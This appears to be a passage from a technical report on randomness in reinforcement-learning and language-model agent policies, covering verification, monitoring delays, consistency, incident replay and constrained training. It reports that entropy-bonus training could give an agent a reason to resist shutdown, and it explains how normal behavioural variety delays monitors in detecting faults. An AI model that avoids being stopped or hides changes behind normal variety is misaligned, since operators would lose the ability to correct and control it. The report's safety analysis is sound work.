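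In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. The mode policy, which always takes the most probable action, never collides, but the stochastic policy, which draws each action at random, is certain to collide eventually. The calculation had no time limit, so collisions may still be rare. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of colliding at every step would also be certain to collide eventually, but only after a million steps on average. The probability of a collision within a set limit, such as 1,000 steps, would be more useful to operators.

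A probability over a fixed period also lets operators set a risk budget. If they accept a 1% chance of any failure in 10,000 runs, each run can have about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. With 100 risky steps per run, that allows about one in 100 million per step. For a softmax over two actions at a temperature of 1, the harmful action's score would have to be at least 18.4 points below the safe one's. Confirming the one-in-a-million figure by testing would take three million runs without a failure. Bacci and Parker's bounds of 3% and 6% are far above that figure.

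### Verifying language models

Language models are much harder to verify. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) checked a very small one, with four layers and a 53-token vocabulary, that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. A version trained on 15% of the data got every test plan right when it always chose the most likely token. But it assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans it would never produce that way.

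One verification program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and counts the remaining probability as unexplored. If it finds no invalid plans but leaves 3% unexplored, the chance of an invalid plan could be anywhere from zero to 3%. Proving that the chance is below 1 in 100,000 would require leaving less than 0.001% unexplored. This gets harder as texts get longer, because even two plausible tokens at each step allow about a million possible plans after 20 tokens and about 10^150 possible texts after 500.

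Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by fixing the random seed, so that the same prompt always produced the same action. This let them verify small open models on simple games. The result holds only for that seed, so an operator who verifies a model this way and then deploys it with fresh random draws is deploying an unverified policy.

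Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the networks behind language models, and rare failures over long periods among the open problems. They also note that most methods assume an accurate model of the environment and that there are no standard benchmarks for verifying behaviour over many steps.

### When the environment is random anyway

One largely correct objection to this argument is that the real world is random, so deterministic policies need probabilistic analysis too. In Frozen Lake, a game used to verify language models, the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways, so even a deterministic policy has only some probability of avoiding the holes. Bacci and Parker's earlier work also used probabilities to verify deterministic policies whose actions sometimes fail. In Freeway and Avoidance, switching off the policy's randomness made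 no visible difference to the result.

If the environment causes a failure in one run in 1,000 and the policy's random draws add a failure in one run in 100,000, removing the draws barely changes the total failure rate. The operator would do better to reduce the failures caused by the environment.

But a deterministic policy can have a "never" guarantee even in a random environment. In Crazy Climber, each state had an average of four possible next states under the mode policy, yet none of the random outcomes led to a collision. All of the risk came from the random policy's own draws. The same is true of an agent that can delete a database, if nothing else puts the database in danger.

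Randomness in the environment is also no reason to randomize the policy, at least when the only aim is to avoid failure. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that, for the kinds of requirement it checks, a deterministic policy without memory can achieve the best possible probability of meeting the requirement, even in a random environment. This assumes the policy can see the full state. An agent that can't tell two rooms apart may need to act randomly to get out of both.

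## Monitoring and correcting a policy whose actions vary

A monitor detects when a deployed policy starts to misbehave by comparing its actions with those its operators expect. If a deterministic warehouse robot always turns left at a certain junction, a single right turn there means that something has changed. A fault that makes it turn right 5% of the time takes 20 visits on average to detect.

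If a robot's stochastic policy sometimes turns right, one right turn doesn't prove that the policy has changed. The monitor has to judge whether right turns have become more frequent, which takes longer the more often the robot normally turns right.

### How long normal variety hides a fault

Suppose the robot normally turns right on 1% of its visits and a fault raises this to 6%. A right turn is six times as likely with the fault as without it, so each one multiplies the odds of a fault by 6. A left turn is slightly less likely with the fault (94% against 99%), so each one multiplies the odds by 0.95. In logarithms, this becomes a running total that rises by 1.79 for a right turn and falls by 0.052 for a left turn. Once the fault is present, the average rise per visit is

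0.06 × ln(0.06/0.01) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.99) = 0.0588

Statisticians call this average the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, of the two rates. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 1,000, or 6.91, so the monitor needs an average of about 117 visits (6.91/0.0588).

Now suppose the robot normally turns right on 20% of its visits and the same fault raises this to 25%. Each right turn multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the average rise is

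0.25 × ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.80) = 0.00738

The monitor now needs about 935 visits, eight times as many. By then the fault has caused about 47 extra right turns:

| Normal rate | Rate with the fault | Average visits before detection | Extra right turns by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| 1% | 6% | 117 | 6 |
| 20% | 25% | 935 | 47 |

In practice, no one knows when a fault will begin, and months of normal left turns would push the total far below zero. The standard remedy, CUSUM, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that no other method has a noticeably shorter delay when false alarms must be very rare. A threshold of ln 1,000 keeps false alarms at least 1,000 visits apart on average. Raising this spacing to a million visits only doubles the delays, to about 235 and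 1,870 visits, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the spacing.

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold makes false alarms more likely. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a change too small to see by eye began at observation 500. A monitor with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later, but one with a threshold of 1 had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

These figures assume that the monitor knows both rates and that visits are independent. Real monitors rarely know what a fault will look like, so they usually take longer.

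Monitors can also detect faults much faster if they have data on where variety is normal. Suppose the 20% is an average over many junctions, and the robot turns right 60% of the time at a third of them but never at the others. If the fault adds 5 percentage points everywhere, the monitor can ignore the junctions where right turns are normal and wait for a single right turn at any of the others. This takes about 30 visits instead of 935.

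Monitoring a more informative signal also helps. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers a monitor that tracks 33 features of a language model's output to detect when the model starts making things up. By the paper's estimate, each token adds about 3.5 to the total, nearly 500 times as much as a visit in the 20% example. Under a simplified statistical model, the shortest possible delay with one false alarm per 100 tokens would be about 1.3 tokens, but real detectors may be much slower.

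### Training an agent to be predictable

Developers can also train the agent to behave in ways that are easier to predict. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, do this by maximising

expected return − k × entropy rate

where k sets the price of unpredictability. The entropy rate is the average entropy of the agent's next state, given where it has been so far. If a robot moves to one of two squares with equal probability at every step, its entropy rate is ln 2, and an observer faces 1,024 equally likely routes after ten steps. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the uncertainty over ten steps is equivalent to fewer than two equally likely routes.

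The entropy rate differs from the policy's entropy because it measures randomness in where the agent ends up. An agent that chooses at random between two buttons with the same effect has some policy entropy but an entropy rate of zero. A deterministic agent on a slippery floor has zero policy entropy but a positive entropy rate.

The entropy rate is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on the whole policy, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead penalise the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen its action. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this substitute also minimises the entropy rate. But the substitute ignores randomness in the agent's choices. If the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, the substitute is zero for every policy, including a completely random one. The penalty therefore steers the agent away from states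 where the outcomes of its actions are unpredictable, without necessarily making its choices less random.

They designed two grid-world tasks based on situations where robots work near people, though no people took part. In one, the agent has to get past moving obstacles. It can switch them off first, but doing so lowers its reward for success from 1 to 0.95. An agent trained with PPO, the common algorithm discussed earlier, dodges the obstacles, while the agent trained for predictability consistently switches them off. In the other task, a short route crosses slippery ground where the agent has a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. The PPO agent takes this route, while the agent trained for predictability walks around the slippery ground.

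The price was higher for simulated walking robots. These are the average returns when each agent took the mean of its action distribution instead of sampling:

| Robot | No penalty | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 | 3,414 | 2,279 | 1,794 | 1,212 |
| Ant | 3,014 | 3,185 | 2,633 | 1,612 | 1,218 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 | 5,116 | 5,342 | 5,687 | 4,463 |

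Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the returns as near-optimal, depending on k. That is fair at a k of 0.05, but at 0.5 Walker and Ant lost about 60% of their returns. Most standard deviations were above 1,000, so the small gains may be due to chance. At the highest penalty, the typical squared error in predicting Ant's movements was about a thousand times smaller. But Ant's runs also lasted longer and earned much less, which suggests that it hardly moved.

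Switching off sampling was an easier improvement. Without any penalty, taking the mean action instead of a random one raised the return of all three robots by more than 20% and lowered their measured entropy rates.

Predictable behaviour isn't always safe. In a highway simulation, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, and their runs lasted longer. In a second simulation, where a roundabout was the main source of complexity, they drove through it at a constant high speed to get out as soon as possible.

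### How consistent current agents are

The best measurements of run-to-run variation in language-model agents come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, first appeared February 2026). The final version tests 15 models on general research questions and simulated airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, and the researchers scored its consistency from 0 to 1 in several ways.

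For outcomes, the score on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. For actions, one score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. The resource score falls as the use of resources such as time and computing varies more between runs.

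The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over both sets of tasks, cover these ranges:

| What the score compares | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Use of resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |

An agent would get an outcome score of 0.87 if one of its five runs went differently on about a fifth of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest. The scores in the February version were too low because a mistake in the formula set a task's score to zero unless all five runs agreed.

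Agents chose a similar mix of actions each time but varied the order, so a monitor that checks for a fixed order will raise more false alarms than one that checks the mix. But a monitor that checks only the types of action can't distinguish deleting the right file from deleting the wrong one. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates an agent's choice of tools from the details it gives them, and hypothesises that the details vary much more.

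Consistency has improved little over two years of new models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so much of the variation remained with sampling switched off. The section on language-model temperature explains what causes this remaining variation.

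An agent can get a high score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved only 17% of its tasks but had an outcome score of 0.80. This matters if developers train for consistency. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports that fine-tuning agents on a measure of how much their runs diverge made them significantly more consistent, but notes that consistency is independent of correctness.

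Variation between runs can help a monitor spot likely errors. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 multi-step questions. The models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths across the ten runs, but only 41–65% of the time where they took four or more. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points but left about 40% of questions unanswered.

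This check works because the runs can differ. A fully deterministic agent would produce the same result every time, right or wrong. Sampling therefore has an advantage, but operators can get it without random actions in deployment. They can sample several plans without carrying them out, and act only if the plans agree. Repeating the real task would be a bad idea if it involved sending a payment, for example.

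### Entropy as a guide to what matters

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) give the strongest argument against treating randomness as a nuisance for operators. Maximum-entropy training makes a policy act randomly where the choice of action has little effect on the return and consistently where it has a large effect. Low entropy therefore marks what they call critical states, and an operator who can't review every situation can review those first.

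For example, with alpha at 1 and two actions whose soft values are 1.0 and 0.9, the entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum. If the values are 1.0 and −4, it is 0.04. A driving policy should have high entropy on an empty road and low entropy when the car in front brakes hard. A policy trained only for return may be nearly deterministic in both situations, so its entropy wouldn't distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 60 people and two driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar (one per 700 steps and one per 640, respectively), but the less trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations. People who saw ten critical states from each policy were significantly more likely to take control from the worse one, while people who watched a minute of driving or saw randomly chosen situations were not. The experiment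 supports using critical states to supervise a policy, though participants' trust ratings for the two policies didn't differ significantly.

Using low entropy to identify important states can still miss some of them. In the three-action example from the section on rare harmful actions, A and B are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and the harmful action C is worth −4. The entropy is 0.71, about 65% of the maximum, because the policy has two good actions to choose from. The state therefore looks fairly unimportant even though C is disastrous. Huang and colleagues also propose measuring the best action's value minus the average, which is 1.7 in this state and flags it much better. They found this measure more reliable in practice.

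Neither measure helps if the policy's learned value for C is wrong. If that value is 0.8, the entropy is more than 99% of the maximum and the value gap is only 0.1. By both measures, the choice seems to hardly matter, but the policy takes the harmful action 30% of the time.

An operator could still notice that a critical state is missing from the list. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 participants, using made-up sets of critical states for the video game Pong. Participants trusted a policy much less when they saw it take a wrong action in a critical state. When the set left out a critical state, their trust didn't fall significantly, although they showed a weak tendency to take control more often. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that operators would catch errors that can't be detected from the policy's entropy.

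*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea in CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. An agent could ask an expert for help whenever its entropy was unusually high. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall, where the coin had always been in training. Asking based on entropy improved the agent's results, but asking the same number of times at random moments worked significantly better.

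These agents used PPO, so this isn't a direct test of maximum-entropy policies. Huang and colleagues take high entropy to mean that the choice doesn't matter, while Trinh and colleagues take it to mean that the agent doesn't know what to do. An operator who sees only the entropy value can't tell which is true. In CoinRun, the misplaced coin produced neither signal, probably because the agent's internal representation didn't include the coin.

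The image still contained the information needed to decide when to call the expert. When Trinh and colleagues trained a separate system on the new levels to make that decision, it called the expert 11% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Operators can't normally train on situations they don't anticipate, but this result is a reason to base a monitor on more than the information the policy itself uses.

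### Reconstructing an incident

After an accident, engineers want to repeat the decision that caused it. Randomness doesn't have to prevent this, because computers normally draw their random numbers from a formula. Given the same starting number, or seed, the formula produces the same sequence every time.

On one square beside the cliff, the grid-world policy from the background section goes right with a probability of 90%, up with 8%, and left and down with 1% each. To choose an action, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. The agent goes right if the number is below 0.90, up if it is from 0.90 to 0.98, left if it is from 0.98 to 0.99, and down, over the edge, if it is higher. A draw of 0.993, for example, makes the agent fall. Anyone who has the number and the probabilities can reproduce that decision.

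To make this possible, the system should log:

- the seed and how many numbers the software had already drawn
- what the policy observed
- the probabilities of the available actions, and the action taken
- the sampling temperature and the exact versions of the policy and its software

The action probabilities are the most useful information for deciding on a repair. If the policy gave the harmful action a probability of 1%, the accident came from an unlikely draw, and lowering the temperature or blocking the action may be enough. If the probability was 70%, the harmful action was the policy's most likely choice, and the policy needs retraining.

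Replaying the same draw is a poor test of a repair, though. Suppose the engineers retrain the policy so that the probability of going down drops from 1% to 0.5% and the probability of going left rises by the same amount. The draw of 0.993 now sends the agent left, so the replay looks like a success, but the agent still falls once in 200 visits on average. The engineers have to check the new probability or run the large numbers of repeats described in the section on testing.

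Logging also makes monitoring faster. If the operators give a trusted copy of the policy the same observations and random numbers, it should make the same choices, so a single difference shows that the deployed version has changed. This removes the 935-visit delay in detecting corrupted software or tampering. The comparison doesn't catch flaws the policy had from the beginning, since the copy has them too.

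None of this lets outsiders predict the actions, provided that the seed is secret and hard to guess. A seed based on the time of day would be too easy to guess. An opponent who steals the seed and the policy can predict every choice in a known situation, so the log needs the same protection as a password.

Exact replay can fail because small numerical differences between computers can change the probabilities slightly and so change which action is drawn. The log should therefore include the action itself. Replaying a whole run also requires recordings of everything the environment did, because customers and other traffic won't behave the same way again. Companies that rent a model may not have the necessary access: Rabanser and colleagues note that the usual interfaces to leading models don't expose the underlying token scores.

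### Unpredictability and resistance to being stopped

A system can be unpredictable and still easy to stop. A robot that picks its route at random halts every time if its emergency switch cuts the power to its motors. An agent that always disables its switch is predictable but very hard to control. Operators therefore need to test whether they can stop a system separately from whether it behaves consistently.

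Randomness can make stopping unreliable if the stop order goes through the policy, as when an operator types "stop" and relies on a language model to comply. If the model fails to comply 1% of the time, a system that is deleting files may do a lot of damage before the operator's second attempt. A switch outside the policy avoids this problem.

Maximum-entropy training could give an agent a reason to avoid being stopped, because a stopped agent earns no more entropy bonus. With alpha at 0.1 and an average entropy of 0.69 per step, 1,000 further steps would add 69 points to the task reward. This is a deduction from the training objective, not an experimental result, and it applies only if the agent could influence its own shutdown during training. Deploying the agent deterministically wouldn't remove the behaviour once the agent had learned it.

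How soon to step in depends on how disruptive the intervention is. Rabanser and colleagues list warnings, pauses, rollbacks and shutdowns as possible responses, and suggest thresholds that account for how critical the task is and whether its actions can be undone. In the junction example, a brief pause might be worthwhile once the evidence reaches 20 to 1, which takes about 51 visits at the 1% rate and 406 at the 20% rate. Before the pause, the robot with the 20% rate makes about 20 extra wrong turns, compared with two or three for the robot with the 1% rate.

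## Limiting harm with constraints in training and in use

Constraints are meant to limit harm in advance, whereas monitoring detects misbehaviour after it has begun. Some constraints offer stronger guarantees than others. Some keep average harm below a limit, some limit the harm in the worst runs, and some rule out harmful actions altogether, provided that the operators' model of what is dangerous is correct.

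### Limits on average harm

In a constrained decision problem, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at every step. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d, a limit the designers choose. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) explains that if each unsafe action costs 1, a d far below 1 keeps the agent away from harm, while a d above 1 allows several unsafe actions per run. Because the cost is separate from the reward, designers don't have to decide how many points of reward to subtract for a collision.

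Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. Route A earns 10 points at no cost, while route B, through a crowded hall, earns 20 points at a cost of 5. If the robot takes B with probability p, it earns 10 + 10p on average, at an average cost of 5p. If the average cost can't exceed 1, the best policy takes B 20% of the time and earns 12 on average. The only deterministic policy within that limit always takes A, which earns 10.

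A limit that applies on average can therefore make a random policy optimal even when the agent sees everything relevant, but it requires little randomness. Krishnamurthy (2015) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes* that the optimal policy needs to be random in at most as many states as there are constraints. With one limit, that means at most one state, whereas an entropy bonus makes the policy random in every state.

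Raising the limit to 3 lets the robot take B 60% of the time and earn 16. The mode policy now always takes B, at a cost of 5, so switching off the randomness breaks the limit. Lowering the sampling temperature to T = 0.5 also breaks it, because B's probability rises from 60% to 69% and the average cost from 3 to about 3.5. With the limit of 1, the same change lowers B's probability from 20% to 6%. A team that trains a policy to meet an average limit therefore has to measure the cost again at the temperature used in deployment.

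A policy doesn't always need randomness to make full use of a limit on average cost. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the starting situation and the outcomes of actions vary so finely that no single one has a positive probability. The policy can then base its choice on the situation instead of a coin flip. If parcel weights vary continuously, for example, the robot could take B only with the lightest 20% of parcels. Its average cost would be the same, but its operators could predict every choice.

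A stricter kind of limit also removes the need for randomness. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers limits that must hold from every point the agent can reach, not only on average from the start. A random choice is then acceptable only if every possible option is acceptable by itself, so the agent may as well always pick the best one. If the limit is 3, route B is unacceptable because its cost is 5, so the robot always takes A.

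### Putting a price on harm

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to put a price on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training maximises

return − lambda × cost

and adjusts the price, lambda, as it goes. Lambda rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

In the two-route example, B is worth 20 − 5 × lambda, so the routes are equally good when lambda is 2. The best policy always takes B when lambda is below 2 and always takes A when it is above 2. A learner without an entropy bonus may therefore switch back and forth between the routes as lambda moves around 2. Kim and colleagues warn that multipliers can oscillate this way. When they replaced their own update rule with a multiplier on one simulated robot, violations hardly changed but the score fell from 10.1 to about zero.

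Lambda also shows how much randomness is worth. When lambda is 2, the return can't exceed 10 + 2d, which is 12 for a limit of 1 and 16 for a limit of 3. The best deterministic policy earns 10, which is 2 points short of the first bound and 6 short of the second. This shortfall is called the duality gap, and Ono, El Chamie and colleagues prove in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) that randomising gains exactly that much. Their controller picks one complete plan at random at the start, from a list with at most one more plan than there are constraints. Operators can check every plan in advance. The gap disappears if the robot has intermediate options, such as a route that earns 12 at a cost of 1.

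SAC-Lagrangian adds a safety multiplier to soft actor-critic. It learns one estimate of the return and another of the cost, and the probability of an action is proportional to

exp((estimated return − lambda × estimated cost)/alpha)

With alpha at 1, the robot takes B 20% of the time when lambda is 2.28 and 60% of the time when lambda is 1.92. The entropy bonus replaces the sudden switch at 2 with a gradual change, which makes the right lambda easier to find. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to keep some entropy: the optimal constrained policy may itself be random.

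Alpha divides lambda, so doubling alpha halves the effect of the safety penalty on the policy, and lambda has to double to restore it. Many versions adjust alpha automatically to keep the policy's entropy above a minimum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that alpha is then also a Lagrange multiplier and rises when the policy is too deterministic.

Sometimes no policy can meet both limits. Suppose the average-cost limit is 0.2, so the robot may take B at most 4% of the time, but the minimum entropy is 0.325, which requires each route to have a probability of at least 10%. At 4% the entropy is too low, so alpha rises, and at 10% the cost is too high, so lambda rises. Both weights keep growing, and the policy ends up taking B between 4% and 10% of the time, depending on how fast each weight adjusts.

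Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a low minimum entropy, or no minimum, for safety-critical tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative entropy target or a separate safety layer. Some developers go further and remove almost all of soft actor-critic's reward for randomness. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the settings for SAC-Lagrangian fix alpha, the weight on that reward, at 0.00001 on tasks where a robot has to reach a goal past hazards. On tasks that limit a robot's speed, alpha starts at 0.2 and adjusts automatically.

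A multiplier also gives little protection while the agent is learning. Yang, Simão and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) that SAC-Lagrangian finds a safe policy only at the end of training. Developers who use it usually need a simulator or a laboratory where violations do no damage.

### Limits on the worst runs

A policy can meet an average limit and still exceed it in most runs. In the 2021 paper's example, an agent decides twice whether to move, and each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on the average total cost is 1.95. A policy that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, but in 81% of runs it moves both times and exceeds the limit by 0.05. An average limit can also allow rare but very large costs, which are usually more dangerous. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the rest has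 an average cost of 1.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures such cases by averaging the cost over the worst runs. The designers choose what share of runs to count. For the policy with the rare cost of 100, the average is 10 over the worst 10% of runs and 100 over the worst 1%. Choosing a smaller share makes the limit more cautious.

In the two-route example, a robot that takes B in 2% of runs has a CVaR of 1 at the 10% level, because a fifth of its worst runs cost 5 and the rest cost nothing. The table compares the best policies under different limits:

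| Limit | How often the robot takes B | Average return | Cost of the mode policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 20% | 12 | 0 |
| Average cost at most 3 | 60% | 16 | 5 |
| Average over the worst 10% at most 1 | 2% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 10% at most 3 | 6% | 10.6 | 0 |
| No cost in any run | Never | 10 | 0 |

The worst-case limits take away most of the gain from randomising. They also make the mode policy safe here, since B can't become the more likely route without breaking the limit. But a robot that takes B 2% of the time still has an 87% chance of taking it at least once in 100 runs.

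Worst-case soft actor-critic, the method in the 2021 paper, raises the safety multiplier when the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit, instead of when the average cost does. The original version learns the mean and variance of the total cost and assumes that it follows a bell curve. At the 10% level this gives

CVaR = mean + 1.75 × standard deviation

Random actions that sometimes lead to high costs increase the standard deviation, so this limit discourages them even if the average cost stays the same.

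The bell curve can be badly wrong for rare disasters. For the policy that costs 100 in 1% of runs, the standard deviation is about 10. The formula overestimates the CVaR at the 10% level, giving 18 instead of 10, and greatly underestimates it at the 1% level, giving about 28 instead of 100. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the bell curve may underestimate costs. It adds a version that learns the quantiles of the cost directly, and reports that this version behaves more conservatively and controls risk better in complex environments.

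The method also defines safety more strictly than its training enforces it. The definition requires the CVaR to stay within the limit after every action the policy takes, which would rule out route B entirely. But training adjusts the multiplier using an average over stored experience, so many safe situations can offset a few dangerous ones.

Kim and colleagues compared average and worst-case limits on a real wheeled robot that had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles. Each method had ten runs:

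| Method | Limit on | Entropy bonus | Reward | Violations | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Average cost | No | 7.4 | 616.1 | 8 |
| TRC | CVaR | No | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic | CVaR | Yes | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| SafeTAC | CVaR | Yes (Tsallis) | 21.4 | 20.7 | 0 |

CPO and TRC are the most informative pair to compare, since TRC extends CPO's approach with a CVaR limit. TRC also had between a tenth and a fifth as many violations as CPO on four simulated robots. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) likewise reports that two earlier methods with CVaR limits had fewer violations than methods with average limits. However, ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 26%.

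Worst-case soft actor-critic had no violations but earned very little reward. Kim and colleagues attribute its caution to an overestimated multiplier. A robot that barely moves can meet almost any safety limit, so operators should read violation counts together with the reward.

The more recent *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines quantile estimates with a multiplier that responds to the worst runs. Its method had the lowest cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks and cut costs by 19–63% on the tasks that limit a robot's speed. The method also changed how the agent learns its reward estimates, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the worst-case limit.

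### Tsallis entropy and zero probabilities

Even with all these limits, a softmax policy still gives harmful actions some probability. The problem gets worse as the number of actions grows, as *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) points out. Suppose alpha is 1, one action is worth 1, and every other action is worth −4. The policy takes a bad action 0.7% of the time if there is only one, and 40% of the time if there are 100.

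Replacing ordinary (Shannon) entropy with Tsallis entropy can bring those probabilities to exactly zero. With the index at 2, the case described in the section on rare harmful actions, training sets a cut-off value and gives no probability to any action below it. The probability of every other action is

(value − cut-off)/(2 × entropy weight)

and the cut-off is wherever these probabilities add up to one. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper on the same family of policies, gives an equivalent rule for deciding which actions to keep. For the example with 100 bad actions and an entropy weight of 1, the cut-off is −1, so the bad actions get zero probability however many there are.

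In the earlier three-action example, an entropy weight of 1 puts the cut-off at −0.05, far above the harmful action C's value of −4. Raising the weight lowers the cut-off, which reaches −4 at a weight of about 5, and C becomes possible again. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than 1 has the opposite effect. Whether a harmful action has zero probability therefore depends on the entropy weight relative to the size of the rewards, just as the amount of randomness does in soft actor-critic.

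The policy also depends on the index, which *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a dial. Near 1 the policy is a softmax, at 2 it drops clearly inferior actions, and at large values it approaches a policy that always takes the best action. In the three-action example, with the entropy weight at 1, an index of 1.4 still gives C zero probability. At 1.2, C is just above the cut-off and gets a probability of about one in five million. The chance of choosing C at least once in 1,000 steps would then be 0.02%, compared with 97% for the softmax.

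Kim and colleagues tested these two indices, along with ordinary entropy, while keeping the rest of their method the same. The table shows their violation figures at the end of training, with TRC for comparison:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary entropy | Index 1.2 | Index 1.4 | TRC, no entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Car | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
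| Doggo | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Jackal | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

The benefit is clear only for Jackal, where an index of 1.2 cut violations by two thirds and raised the score from 4.5 to 8.2. For the other robots, the differences are small, with some results better and others worse. These are averages over five trained agents, with no measure of how much the agents differed. In Kim and colleagues' results for Car, ordinary entropy scored slightly higher than an index of 1.2 (18.7 against 18.2), although they write that 1.2 performed best.

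TRC, which has no entropy bonus, had the fewest violations and the highest scores for Point and Jackal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy bonus can make a policy slightly more dangerous. But the bonus raised scores for Car and Doggo, so the choice between Tsallis entropy and no entropy depends on the task.

An agent that gives an action zero probability during training can't discover that it misjudged the action, because it never tries it. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) describes policies with an index of 2 as suitable for safety-sensitive tasks such as robotics. But it adds that methods that learn these policies from action values often explore too little, and so typically perform worse than methods with ordinary entropy.

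### Giving rare unsafe actions more weight in training

Another approach changes how strongly rare mistakes affect training. An agent has little data on actions it rarely samples, so its estimate of how often it will take them may be wrong. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes each update more pessimistic. It first looks for a nearby policy that does worse, then uses that policy to work out how the current one should change.

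They analyse a policy that draws actions from a bell curve. By their formula, with the shift they use as an illustration, a sampled unsafe action three standard deviations from the mean pushes the policy away about 30% more strongly than in an ordinary update. An equally rare action that turned out well pulls the policy towards it about 24% less strongly. For actions one standard deviation from the mean, the update changes by only about 1%.

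Mani and colleagues added this step to several existing methods and tested them on four simulated tasks, with five trained agents for each setting. Safety, performance or both improved on every task. Both the average and the worst runs improved. For a four-legged robot, the cost at the 95th percentile fell. For a two-legged walker, the 95th percentile stayed near one fall per run, so at least about one run in 20 still ended in a fall. The improvement there appeared only at the 80th percentile.

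Only the new step's settings were tuned, while the existing methods' settings stayed fixed, which gives the modified versions an advantage from extra tuning. The method works only if the agent samples the unsafe action and the cost signal marks it as unsafe. It makes slips rarer but does not protect against a harmful action that training scores highly.

### Penalties large enough to make harm rare

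Designers can avoid multipliers and cost estimates by subtracting a large fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent fails. Massiani and colleagues cite their earlier result that, without an entropy bonus, the best policy under any penalty above some finite size is also the best policy that never fails.

With an entropy bonus, as in the cliff world, no finite penalty brings the probability of unsafe actions to zero. But Massiani and colleagues prove that for any delta above zero, the optimal policy is delta-safe once the penalty is large enough, so designers can push the probability of each unsafe action below any positive level they choose. By the same theorem, a large enough penalty brings the policy's probabilities for safe actions as close as designers like to those of the best policy that never fails. The mode policy never fails once the penalty exceeds some finite value. The next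 section considers how well it withstands disturbances.

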